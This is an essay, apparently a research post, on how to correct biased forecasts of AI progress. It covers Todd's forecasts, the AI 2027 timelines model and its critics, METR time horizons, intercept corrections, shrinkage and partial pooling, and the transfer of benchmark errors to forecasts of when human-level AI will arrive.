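Todd's March 2025 article argued that four sources of AI progress would continue through 2028: initial training on large amounts of data, reinforcement learning, longer computation when answering, and software that helps AI work as an agent. All four have continued so far, but about half of Todd's figures for the end of 2026 were too low, so the reasoning was more accurate than the growth rates.

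One of the two reasons Todd gives is that in early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of the forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the faster trend then continued. Based on METR's doubling times, time horizons double 1.7 times a year at the 2019–2025 rate and 3.1 times a year at the rate since 2024. A forecast halfway between, at 2.4 doublings a year, is too low by a factor of 1.6 after one year and 2.6 after two.

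If both trends seemed equally likely, the halfway forecast was a reasonable hedge, but it was bound to miss whichever trend continued. A wide range covering both would have been better than a confident number in the middle. But a forecaster who picks the midpoint every time progress speeds up is biased, and Todd admits to also giving too little weight to further acceleration.

Todd's other mistake was not fully appreciating that gaining two points at a very low score is a much larger step than gaining two points in the middle of the scale. Suppose a score has just risen from 2% to 4%. If progress in log odds stays steady, the score will reach about 8%, 15%, 26%, 42% and 60% over the next five equal periods. Adding two points each period would give only 14% by the end. The two methods differ by only about two points in the first period, so a forecaster who checks only short forecasts could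 go on making this mistake for years.

### The *AI 2027* timelines model: when the structure is wrong

Alongside *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project published a model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do any coding task an AI company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two versions extended METR's time horizons until they reached a threshold. It gave about 45% weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

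In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, criticized the model's structure. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. A starting horizon of a few nanoseconds would give almost the same forecast as one of 15 minutes.

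titotal also ran the model backwards. It included a multiplier for how much AI speeds up AI research, set at 1.1 for early 2025, where 1 means no help from AI. For 2022 the model gave about 0.6, which would mean that AI had been slowing research down. With only eleven data points, titotal added, many curves fit the past equally well. Two that fit almost identically gave a horizon of a few months and an infinite one for 2030.

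Kokotajlo and Lifland accepted some of this. A bug had caused the odd multiplier. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the code gave about 3.1 when Lifland had intended about 1.9. Fixing that alone delayed the median by nine months. Fixing all the errors that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found moved Lifland's median in this version from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

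They kept the accelerating curve, and even thought they should have given it more weight. An AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, they argued, so growth must eventually become faster than exponential. They also rejected the nanosecond example, because a model with a much shorter horizon would be at an earlier point on the curve, where doublings take longer. Anyone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore also lengthen the first doubling. This answers the objection about the arithmetic, but the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time still rested largely on intuition. They agreed that many curves fit the limited data, but thought an imperfect model was still better than intuition alone.

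The replacement model, released in December 2025, has three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding. The model still extends METR's trend, but it ties the trend to effective compute instead of calendar time, and it allows for slower growth in chips, investment and staff. In the second, AI becomes as good as the best human researcher at choosing and interpreting experiments. In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers until it reaches superintelligence or runs short of computing power.

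With median settings, the forecast date for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the five-year delay roughly as follows.

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI's help with research before the milestone | 2 years |
| New estimates, mostly of how time horizons grow | 1 year |
| Slower expected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
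| Treating computing power for experiments as a limit on research | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 of the five years came from time horizons growing more slowly than the old model had predicted. Most of the difference came from changes to the model and to the authors' judgments. For example, the old model had assumed that research never gets harder, so doubling the research effort would always double the pace of progress. Rerunning that model with the true time horizons would have left most of the five-year difference in place.

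Fixing a real fault doesn't guarantee a better forecast, since another fault may have been cancelling it out. All the main changes in December moved the dates later. But events have since run at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, and three months later AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the medians for the Automated Coder earlier again. It is too soon to say which model was closer.

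The link between time horizons and real coding work remained weak. In the 2025 model, one forecaster thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months, and Lifland thought ten years. Those estimates differ by 6.3 doublings, or about two years of progress at the pace since 2024. In August 2026 the group added two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive, one based on how much AI speeds up companies' software engineers and one based on AI revenue. Kokotajlo's results from the three methods nearly agreed, which is somewhat reassuring, but he chose the settings for all three.

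### Testing the explanation on new forecasts

With eight possible causes and only a few correlated errors, at least one cause will fit almost any record. An explanation deserves more trust if someone wrote it down before the outcome was known. Cotra warned in her report that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Nostalgebraist, a blogger who criticized the report, quoted that warning and pointed out how little evidence supported her estimate, but only as an aside to a complaint about Moore's law, the long-run fall in the cost of computing. Both identified the weak input, but neither predicted that it would be too low.

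The forecaster can then test the explanation with a prediction that could fail. If the growth rate was too low, new two-year forecasts made in the old way should miss by about twice as much as one-year forecasts. If the starting figure was wrong, the error should disappear once the forecaster uses the right one. If cautious adjustments caused the error, the unadjusted numbers should be more accurate than the published ones. These tests require making each new forecast with and without the correction and scoring both. They also require forecasting the inputs along with the outcome, as Cotra did in 2020. Her separate figures for spending, prices and algorithms made it possible to find out which one was wrong.

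Todd reports fixing both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecasting more accurately since. The time-horizon forecast, which seemed on track in October, supports this. The LiveCodeBench Pro forecast is less encouraging, because Todd probably made it just as the corrections were taking effect, and AI passed it within weeks. Todd's revenue forecast may turn out too high, which would suggest that a correction learned from benchmarks doesn't apply to revenue.

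A revised model's fit to past results is weaker evidence than its fit to later ones, because the people revising it already know what happened. When Kokotajlo and Lifland fixed the bug in their model, the accelerating curve fit METR's earlier results much better. They attributed this largely to luck, since they hadn't tested the fit before publishing.

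## Choosing the form of the correction

A correction can change a forecast's level, growth rate, timing, probabilities or the width of its uncertainty range, or it can repair the model behind the forecast. The right choice depends on what caused the past errors.

| Correction | Formula | Fits when |
|---|---|---|
| Shift the level | forecast × 2ᵐ, where m is the mean past error in doublings | errors are about the same size for short and long forecasts |
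| Change the growth rate | forecast × 2ᵈʰ, where d is the mean error in doublings a year and h is the number of years ahead | errors grow in proportion to the length of the forecast |
| Stretch or shrink time | start + (forecast date − start) ÷ k, where k is the actual pace divided by the forecast pace | events come in the expected order, but all late or all early |
| Recalibrate probabilities | log odds of p′ = a + b × log odds of p | the forecasts are yes-or-no probabilities |
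| Widen the distribution | median + c × (old percentile − median), with c above 1 | outcomes miss the ranges equally often on both sides |
| Replace a faulty part | rerun the model with the new part | rerunning old forecasts has shown which part was wrong |

### Shifting the level or the growth rate

Economists call the first of these an intercept correction, because the forecaster adds recent errors to the intercept, the constant term in the forecasting equation. The practice had a poor reputation for decades. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026) report in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors* that some economists in the 1960s called such adjustments "ad hoc factors" or "con adjustments".

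Treating a growth error as a level error corrects long forecasts too little and short ones too much. If the assumed growth rate is 0.5 doublings a year too low, raising every forecast by 0.5 doublings leaves a three-year forecast at half the right figure and puts a six-month forecast at about 1.2 times the right figure.

Level shifts and growth corrections both increase the variance of forecast errors, because the past error that the forecaster adds contains noise as well as bias. Clements and Hendry (1996) worked out the size of this increase in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*. Suppose a quantity's growth varies randomly from year to year around a steady rate, and each year's surprise has a variance of 1. An uncorrected forecast four years ahead has an error variance of 4. Adding last year's error once, as a level shift, raises the variance to 5. Adding it to every year's growth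 raises the variance to 20, because the same noise enters four times. Adding the average of the last four errors to every year's growth instead gives a variance of 8.

They then tested the corrections on a model of British wages, prices and unemployment, fitted to data up to the end of 1979. They used it to forecast the years up to early 1993, when the old relationships seem to have broken down. The table shows the wage errors in per cent (a minus means the forecast was too high). The corrections apply to every quarter of the forecast.

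| Correction | Mean error, 1 year ahead | Spread | Mean error, 3 years ahead | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3.6 | 3.8 | −8.9 | 3.7 |
| Latest error | −0.9 | 4.4 | −3.2 | 12.2 |
| Average of last four errors | −1.3 | 2.9 | −4.1 | 8.0 |

Correcting by the latest error and correcting by the average of four errors both improved forecasts one year ahead. Three years ahead, correcting by the latest error removed most of the bias but more than tripled the spread, so the typical total error rose from 9.6% to 12.6%. Correcting by the average reduced it slightly, to 9.0%. A growth correction based on one surprising model release is therefore likely to make AI forecasts less accurate when they look several years ahead.

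### Stretching the time scale

If events follow the expected path at 0.7 of the expected pace, anything forecast for ten months after the start should happen after about 14 months. For a quantity with a constant growth rate, this correction is the same as multiplying the rate by 0.7. It is more useful for a scenario with many linked milestones, because one factor rescales all the dates and keeps the milestones in order.

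The AI Futures Project has applied a pace correction to its own scenario, *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes the method in four steps: write a detailed trajectory, wait, check whether events are roughly following it, and speed up or slow down the rest to match. In February 2026, the project estimated that events were moving at 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario had AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

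The multiplier depends heavily on how the predictions are weighted and which forecast path they are compared with. The 65% figure gives each category of prediction similar weight. Counting each of the 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 are about computing power. METR's time horizon at 80% success was moving at 1.04 times the forecast pace when compared with a central path from the original model, and at 0.66 times when compared with the path on the published graph, which contained an error.

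A fixed multiplier also assumes that the pace won't change. In February the group expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and allowing for that moved the dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By August the AI Futures Project was using a multiplier of 75%, which put the Automated Coder in mid-2027, while 60% would have put it in early 2028. Then in November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI's own help. If that is right, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the speed-up due to AI is five months ahead of the scenario. In August it had been one of the measures furthest behind. Stretching the scenario's later dates by a third would then be a correction in the wrong direction on the measure that matters most for those dates.

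### Adjusting probabilities and ranges

Adding a constant to a probability can push it above 100%, so forecasters make the shift in log odds. The corrected log odds are a + b × the original log odds, and the forecaster can take a and b from the line fitted to past yes-or-no forecasts. With a = 1 and b = 1, a forecast of 10% becomes about 23%, 50% becomes 73%, and 90% becomes 96%.

The same shift works on a milestone forecast if the forecaster applies it to the probability of arrival by each date. The hypothetical forecaster who gave a milestone a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 35% by the end of 2028 and 47% by the end of 2029 would raise these to 40%, 59% and 71%. The median moves from 2030 to 2028.

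Applying the shift to each outcome separately can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. If a question has four possible answers at 25% each, adding 1 to the log odds of each gives 48% four times, a total of 190%. The forecaster should instead order the answers from slowest to fastest progress and shift the probability of progress at least as fast as each answer describes. On questions where "yes" means slow progress, the shift needs the opposite sign.

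Widening a forecast's range leaves its median unchanged. If a forecaster's 80% ranges have contained only 60% of outcomes, and the errors are normally distributed, the ranges should be about 1.5 times as wide. For revenue, with distances measured in doublings, a median of $16 billion and a range of $8 billion to $32 billion would become a range of about $5.7 billion to $45 billion around the same median. Widening alone is the wrong correction for forecasts that keep missing in the same direction. If they have been too low, the wider ranges will contain more outcomes, but the medians will still be too low, and half of the added width will cover outcomes below the old range.

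Widening is also awkward for milestone dates because they can move much further into the future than towards the present. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project thought his model was too confident. It gave the Automated Coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he lowered these to 60% and 80%. In log odds, that is roughly a = −0.2 and b = 0.7. Most of the change reduces confidence, but it also moves the forecast later. Halstead intended this because he expected factors missing from the model to cause delays.

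### Correcting the output or the model

A forecaster can apply any of the corrections so far to a finished forecast without changing the model. Repairing the model is better when the forecaster knows which part is wrong and has enough data to replace it.

The weak part of the AI Futures Project's model of the Automated Coder was its link to time horizons. One of the project's newer methods replaces that link with "coding uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. The method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. In August, Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder milestone. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. If the milestone needed an uplift of 32, it would arrive less than four months later, so the forecast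 is much less sensitive than before to the required level, which nobody can measure yet.

The new part has its own weaknesses. Current uplift is hard to measure, and the estimate of its growth relies partly on surveys in which Anthropic's employees judged their own speed. The AI Futures Project also acknowledges that its authors may have chosen numbers that confirmed their existing views. They tried to choose them before looking at the results, but Lifland had already seen results from the simple version when he set his.

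Repair is often impossible just after a trend changes, because a model with many parts can't be re-estimated from one or two new observations. A simple shift may then be the best choice, even though it has the wrong form. Suppose a quantity, measured in doublings, has followed a straight line with random scatter of standard deviation σ. The line then steepens by d per period, and the forecaster sees one new observation, which is above the old line by d plus scatter. The table gives the expected squared error of the forecast for the following period, leaving out that period's scatter, which is the same in every row.

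| Response | Remaining bias | Added noise | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2d | 0 | 4d² |
| Shift the level by the observed error | d | σ² | d² + σ² |
| Fit a new growth rate | 0 | 4σ² | 4σ² |

The shift is best when d is between about 0.6σ and 1.7σ. Below that range it is better to do nothing, and above it, to change the growth rate at once. After a second observation, a new growth rate beats a shift by the latest error whenever d is above about 0.9σ. Simulations by Castle and colleagues are consistent with this. A new trend gave the best forecasts after one observation when the change in trend was at least twice the scatter, and after two when the change was somewhat smaller. When the trend hadn't changed, fitting a new one made the forecasts worse.

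One recommendation is to correct the first large error as if it came from a one-off shift and leave the old trend in place. If the next error is larger and has the same sign, the trend has probably changed, and the forecaster should check whether a new trend explains both errors better than a shift does. In a test of this procedure on British consumer prices from 2021 to 2024, a trend added in spring 2022 gave forecasts 16 months ahead with a typical error of about 0.5%, through the peak of inflation and the start of its fall. However, the test was done after the event, and the procedure needed four new trends in three years, each after forecasts had already failed.

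*An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) describes these corrections as a kind of insurance. They add error in normal times but prevent long runs of misses in the same direction after a sudden change. They can also make forecasts worse if the change reverses by itself.

A corrected output also can't be used to answer "what if" questions. Hendry and Mizon (1999), in *On Selecting Policy Analysis Models by Forecast Accuracy*, point out that the most accurate forecasts may come from statistical devices with no implications for policy. Adding 0.8 doublings to a revenue forecast may improve it but won't help anyone estimate what a limit on computing power would do. That takes a model that includes the effect of computing power.

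### Counting the same error twice

A forecaster who starts a new forecast from the latest observation has already corrected the old error in the level, so only an error in the growth rate remains. Adding the whole past error to the new forecast corrects part of it twice.

The median AI Digest revenue forecast missed by 0.93 doublings, of which 0.45 came from the outdated starting figure and 0.48 from faster growth than expected. Suppose someone used the same method at the end of 2025 to forecast revenue for the end of 2026, starting from the true figure of $30.4 billion.

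| Correction to the new forecast | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | $103 billion |
| Growth error only (0.48 doublings) | $144 billion |
| Whole past error (0.93 doublings) | $197 billion |

The last forecast is 36% higher than the second only because it corrects for a starting figure the forecaster no longer uses. If the forecaster also re-estimates the growth rate from the latest data, the growth error is gone too, and no correction is needed.

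Stretching a time scale also risks counting a delay twice. Suppose a scenario puts an event 24 months after publication, and after 12 months the world has reached only the scenario's ninth month. At that pace, 0.75 of the scenario's, the remaining 15 months will take 20, which puts the event 32 months after publication. That date already includes the three months lost so far, so adding them again would count them twice.

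A forecast that starts from the latest observation also includes that observation's noise. For example, the 95% interval around METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 spans more than three doublings. It would be better to start from a line fitted through several recent models than from that estimate alone.

Anyone adjusting other people's forecasts has to find out what those forecasters have already changed. Superforecasters had caught up with the experts by spring 2026, so adding their 2022 error to their new forecasts might correct a mistake they have stopped making.

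### Testing the correction on past forecasts

Before using a correction, the forecaster can test it on earlier forecasts. The test is fair only if the correction to each forecast uses only errors the forecaster knew when making that forecast. Suppose each forecast in the invented record of six errors settled before the forecaster made the next one. The correction is the average of all earlier errors, in doublings.

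| Invented forecast | Original error | Correction | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.2 | none | +1.2 |
| 2 | +0.8 | 1.20 | −0.40 |
| 3 | +1.5 | 1.00 | +0.50 |
| 4 | +0.4 | 1.17 | −0.77 |
| 5 | +1.1 | 0.98 | +0.13 |
| 6 | −0.2 | 1.00 | −1.20 |

Over the last five forecasts, the correction cuts the mean squared error from 0.86 to 0.49. Using only the latest error each time, instead of the average, would have cut it only to 0.81, because that correction carries the full noise of a single miss into the next forecast.

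The correction made the sixth forecast much worse, moving it from about 15% above the outcome to 2.3 times the outcome. Before that forecast settled, the correction had looked even better, cutting the mean squared error from 1.07 to 0.25. A correction's past performance therefore looks best just before the errors change direction. The correction is also slow to adjust, so if the seventh error were −0.2 again, correcting by the average of the first six errors would turn it into −1.0.

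The direction of a forecaster's errors can reverse. Cotra entered the AI Digest survey in December 2024, and her review on Planned Obsolescence found that her forecasts had been somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue. She felt that in earlier years she had underestimated benchmarks and overestimated how useful AI would be in practice, although she hadn't recorded clear forecasts. Correcting for those earlier errors would have made both sets of forecasts worse.

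Applying only part of the correction limits the harm if the correction is wrong. Choosing the form before running the test also helps, because one of the six forms will probably fit six errors well by luck. The forms with two adjustable numbers, such as a and b, can fit noise most easily.

### Uplifts for public works

Governments have corrected forecasts in this way for years because public projects tend to cost more and take longer than their planners expect. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, developed a method called reference class forecasting. The forecaster collects finished projects of the same kind, looks at how far each exceeded its estimate, and raises the new estimate enough to give the desired chance of staying within it. The Department for Transport's *TAG*, Britain's guidance on appraising transport schemes, includes a workbook of curves for making this adjustment.

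HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) requires officials to adjust costs, timetables and benefits at the start of every appraisal. They should base the size of the adjustment on their organisation's average past errors and on similar projects elsewhere. If they have no such record, they can use the standard percentages in HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance*, which come from the consultancy Mott MacDonald's 2002 study of past overruns.

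The rules also guard against double counting. In an example from HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), an unusual civil engineering project has an estimated cost of £100 million. A standard uplift of 66% brings the total to £166 million. The planners then find a risk that could add £30 million and spend £10 million to remove it. The estimated cost rises to £110 million, but the uplift falls from £66 million to £36 million because it no longer has to cover that risk. An AI forecaster who repairs part of a model should reduce any shift added to its forecasts in the same way.

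An uplift for AI forecasts would rest on much weaker evidence than one for road estimates. A transport ministry can compare a new road with many finished ones, and most of their overruns had separate causes. AI forecasters have only a few dozen settled questions, and a single year of fast progress can decide many of them. Road estimates also tend to err in the same direction over time, because planners still have reasons to be optimistic. AI forecasts err in different directions on different subjects, and those directions can reverse as forecasters learn from their misses.

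Unlike roads, AI now helps to develop its successors, which can speed up progress. An average of past errors can't reflect an acceleration that has only just begun. The Treasury's rule of starting from one's own past errors is still sound for AI, provided the forecaster keeps a separate correction for each subject and drops each one when its cause has gone.

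## Setting the size of the correction when independent forecasts are few

Dozens of settled AI forecasts may amount to only two or three independent ones, because AI models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Zhu (2026) found in *One Capability or Many?* that one component accounted for 79% of the variance in scores on twelve benchmarks from a single leaderboard. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also finds one large component, plus a second that is barely distinguishable from noise.

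Forecast errors are probably less correlated than scores. Newer models do better on almost every test, which raises the correlation between scores, but forecasters already expect that. Ryan Kearns, whose work Zhu cites, subtracted the improvement that a model's size would predict, and the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. If the correlation between forecast errors is also about 0.48, thirty of them count as about two independent errors.

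With few independent forecasts, a full correction can add more error than it removes. The same trade-off arises with short time series. *Model-based bias correction for short AR(1) and AR(2) processes* (2020) corrects estimates of how strongly each value in a series depends on the one before it. With 15 or 30 observations, the correction removes almost all of the bias but makes the estimates more variable. At 15 observations, it pushes any estimate above 0.5 close to 1.

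### How much of the measured bias to apply

With shrinkage, the forecaster corrects for only a fraction of the measured bias. That fraction depends on how large a bias was plausible beforehand and how precisely the record measures it.

1. Call the true bias b. Before looking at the errors, the forecaster treats b as unknown, centred on zero, with a spread (standard deviation) of τ. Zero is a reasonable centre because forecasters who knew which way they erred would already have adjusted.
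2. The record gives a measured bias m, which is b plus luck. The typical size of the luck is the standard error, s.
3. The forecaster will add w × m to future forecasts, where w is between 0 and 1. The bias that remains is b − wm, which equals (1 − w)b minus w times the luck.
4. The bias and the luck are unrelated, so their average squares add up:

   expected squared error = (1 − w)²τ² + w²s²

5. Raising w leaves less bias uncorrected but brings more luck into the forecast. The sum is smallest when (1 − w)τ² = ws², which gives

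   w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

If the bias and the luck both have normal distributions, Bayes' theorem gives the same answer.

In the invented record of six errors, the measured bias is +0.8 doublings, and τ is assumed to be 0.5. The standard error is 0.25 if the errors are independent and 0.67 if they have a correlation of 0.5.

| Correlation between the invented errors | Weight | Correction, in doublings | In months, if the quantity doubles every four months |
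|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 1.2 |

METR's time horizon has doubled roughly every four months since 2024. The average error is the same in both rows, but the second correction is less than half the size of the first. With a correlation of 0.5, there is still about a one in four chance that the true bias is below zero.

The formula in step 4 gives the expected squared error for each size of correction. With a correlation of 0.5, the error is 0.25 with no correction, 0.44 with the full correction of 0.8, and 0.16 with 36% of that correction. So if the forecaster had to choose between a full correction and none, none would be better.

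Only the correction for the unexplained part of an error needs shrinking. Part of the miss in the AI Digest revenue forecast came from an outdated starting figure, which anyone can replace with the right one, so that part needs a full correction. The correction for the 0.48 doublings from unexpectedly fast growth needs shrinking because that growth may not happen again.

### Choosing and defending the spread

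The spread τ is a judgment, and the size of the correction depends heavily on it. The table shows the correction to the invented record, in doublings, for four values of τ.

| Spread chosen in advance | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Any spread of 0.5 or more gives a similar correction if the errors are independent, but if they are correlated, the choice of spread can affect the correction more than the record does.

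One way to justify a spread is to put it in ordinary terms. A spread of 0.5 doublings means the forecaster starts out about 95% sure that the typical outcome will be between half and twice the forecast. Someone who wouldn't be surprised to find a careful forecaster consistently off by a factor of three should choose a larger spread.

Other people's errors offer a second check. Three settled forecasts of AI revenue and use at work missed by 0.93, 0.77 and 0.51 doublings, which gives a mean square of 0.57. If noise accounts for a variance of 0.38, as in the invented record, the remaining 0.19 is the variance of the bias, and its square root gives a spread of 0.44. Including the AI Digest survey's miss on public concern, −1.68 doublings, raises the spread to 0.87. Four misses are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that a spread of 0.5 is reasonable and perhaps a little low.

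The forecaster should write the spread down before calculating the average error, because it is easy to justify whichever spread gives the preferred answer. The record can still show that the spread was a bad choice. With a spread of 0.25 and independent errors, a measured bias of 0.8 or more in either direction would occur only about 2% of the time, so the spread was probably too small.

In November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% under even the most aggressive version of their model. A result that unlikely is a reason to doubt the model's spread as well as its central forecast.

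The centre can be a value other than zero. Every group with a settled forecast of AI revenue was too low, so a revenue forecaster might start from an expected bias of +0.3 doublings. The correction is then the centre plus w times the distance from the centre to the measured bias. For the invented record with a correlation of 0.5, that is 0.3 + 0.36 × (0.8 − 0.3), or 0.48 instead of 0.29. This is justified only if the other groups' misses are separate evidence. If they come from the same unexpectedly good year as the forecaster's own misses, the correction counts that surprise twice.

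### Borrowing between subjects

If each subject has a separate correction, some corrections are based on only one or two errors, while a single correction for all subjects ignores the differences between them. Partial pooling, also called hierarchical modelling, is a compromise. It gives each subject its own correction but also uses the errors from other subjects, which count for more when the subject has few errors of its own.

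Suppose three of the six invented errors are about company revenue (+1.2, +0.8, +1.5), two are about time horizons (+0.4, +1.1) and one is about AI use at work (−0.2). For simplicity, assume that the errors are independent, that noise within a subject has a variance of 0.25, and that the subjects' true biases vary around a common bias, also with a variance of 0.25. The shrinkage formula then applies again, but each subject's average moves towards the common bias instead of towards zero. For a subject with n errors, the weight on its own average is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.25/n), or n/(n + 1).

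The common bias is +0.67, an average of the three subjects' averages that gives more weight to subjects with more errors. Shrinking it towards zero with a spread of 0.5 leaves +0.44.

| Subject (invented) | Errors | Own average | Weight on own average | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company revenue | 3 | +1.17 | 0.75 | +0.98 |
| Time horizons | 2 | +0.75 | 0.67 | +0.65 |
| AI use at work | 1 | −0.20 | 0.50 | +0.12 |
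| A subject with no record yet | 0 | none | 0 | +0.44 |

Without pooling, the forecaster would lower forecasts of AI use at work because of a single small miss. With one correction for everything, they would raise those forecasts by 0.8 doublings despite that miss. With partial pooling, they would raise the forecasts slightly.

Noise alone would make the subjects' averages differ, so it is hard to measure how much the subjects really differ. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026) deals with this problem for climate models with five simulations each. On average, the observed variance between the models' results equals the true variance between models plus one-fifth of the variance between runs. Subtracting the equivalent noise term for the invented subjects reduces the observed variance from 0.49 to 0.34, a spread of 0.58. That is close to the assumed 0.5,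 but an estimate from three averages could easily be far off.

By the same formulas, asking more questions on the same subjects soon stops helping. Even with a thousand errors on each of three subjects, the estimate of the common bias would still have a variance of about 0.25/3, or a standard error of about 0.29, and only adding subjects would reduce it much further.

Pooling makes sense only for subjects whose forecast errors plausibly have something in common. Revenue and public concern probably don't belong together, since the AI Digest survey missed them in opposite directions. Even forecasts of two measures of the same company can miss in opposite directions. According to the AI Futures Project, OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion in 2025, slightly above the $18 billion in *AI 2027*. But the scenario put valuations at $500 billion by June 2025, and OpenAI's didn't reach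 that level until October.

A new panel member with only one settled forecast can start by correcting for the panel's average bias, then rely more on their own record as it grows. But if all the panel's errors come from the same few months, a shared surprise will look like a shared bias, and every member will overcorrect.

### Widening the range and showing both forecasts

After shrinkage, the forecaster still doesn't know the true bias exactly, and the range should allow for that. The remaining variance in the bias, τ²s²/(τ² + s²), adds to the variance from ordinary noise. Suppose the invented forecaster now predicts that a company's revenue will be $100 billion in a year. The table gives the corrected forecast and an 80% range, assuming the coming year's surprises are new.

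| Correlation between the invented errors | Uncorrected forecast | Corrected forecast | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 billion | $156 billion | $87–279 billion |
| 0.5 | $100 billion | $122 billion | $52–286 billion |

The top of the range is nearly the same in both rows. The main effect of treating the errors as independent is to rule out low revenue, which the forecaster has little basis for doing if the errors were correlated.

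It is best to publish the corrected and uncorrected forecasts together, with the spread and correlation used to calculate the correction, so readers who disagree with either assumption can substitute their own. Anyone who combines several people's forecasts also needs the uncorrected ones, or they may correct the same bias again.

### Should benchmark misses move the date of human-level AI?

Nobody can score forecasts of human-level AI yet, so any correction to them has to come from errors on other questions. The argument for transferring a correction is that the forecasts share an assumption. If someone underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks and used the same growth rate to predict when human-level AI will arrive, their date is probably too late as well.

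Evidence that abilities rise together supports this. Zhu found that models' average score on other benchmarks alone explained 77% of the variance in their scores on four benchmarks meant to represent paid work. Forecasts have also been too low on different kinds of measures. Superforecasters underestimated progress on both the MATH benchmark and the olympiad gold medal, and forecasters were too low on revenue, which isn't a test score.

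People who reject the transfer usually accept the benchmark results but deny that they tell us much about real work. Epoch AI calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. Someone like Erdil could learn that every benchmark forecast was too low and still have little reason to change their AGI date. Epoch AI also points out that the machine-learning tasks in RE-Bench are tidy and give quick feedback, while real research can involve millions of lines of code.

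Studies of AI-written code support this view. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), AI agents attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. They often wrote working code that nobody could easily use as it stood, because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. METR (2026) found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions it studied, all of which had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified. METR doesn't consider this a fundamental limit, since the agents couldn't revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would.

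This gap weakens the argument for transfer only if it is growing. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon in the same study was about 50 minutes when automatic tests did the scoring and about eight minutes when maintainers did. The estimates are shaky because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths. Taken at face value, the gap is 2.6 doublings, or about 11 months of progress if horizons double every four months. If the gap stays at 2.6 doublings, real-world ability is growing as fast as benchmark performance, and a correction to the growth rate transfers in full. If it widens each year, real-world ability is growing more slowly, and only part of the correction transfers. One measurement of one model can't show whether the gap is growing.

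Even a full transfer may move the date less than people expect. Suppose the invented forecaster thinks human-level AI is 12 doublings of time horizon away and that horizons double every four months, so they expect it in four years. Suppose also that their past errors came from assuming too low a growth rate.

| Correction to the growth rate, in doublings a year | Time to the milestone | Change |
|---|---|---|
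| None | 4.0 years | none |
| 0.14 (half of the next row's correction) | 3.8 years | 2 months earlier |
| 0.29 (errors with a correlation of 0.5) | 3.6 years | 4 months earlier |
| 0.64 (independent errors) | 3.3 years | 8 months earlier |

The choice of 12 doublings matters far more. Two forecasters disagreed about the time horizon a superhuman coder would need, and their estimates were about two years of progress apart. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* adds that there may be no finite time horizon that corresponds to the Automated Coder. Benchmark misses cannot settle whether one exists, however many there are.

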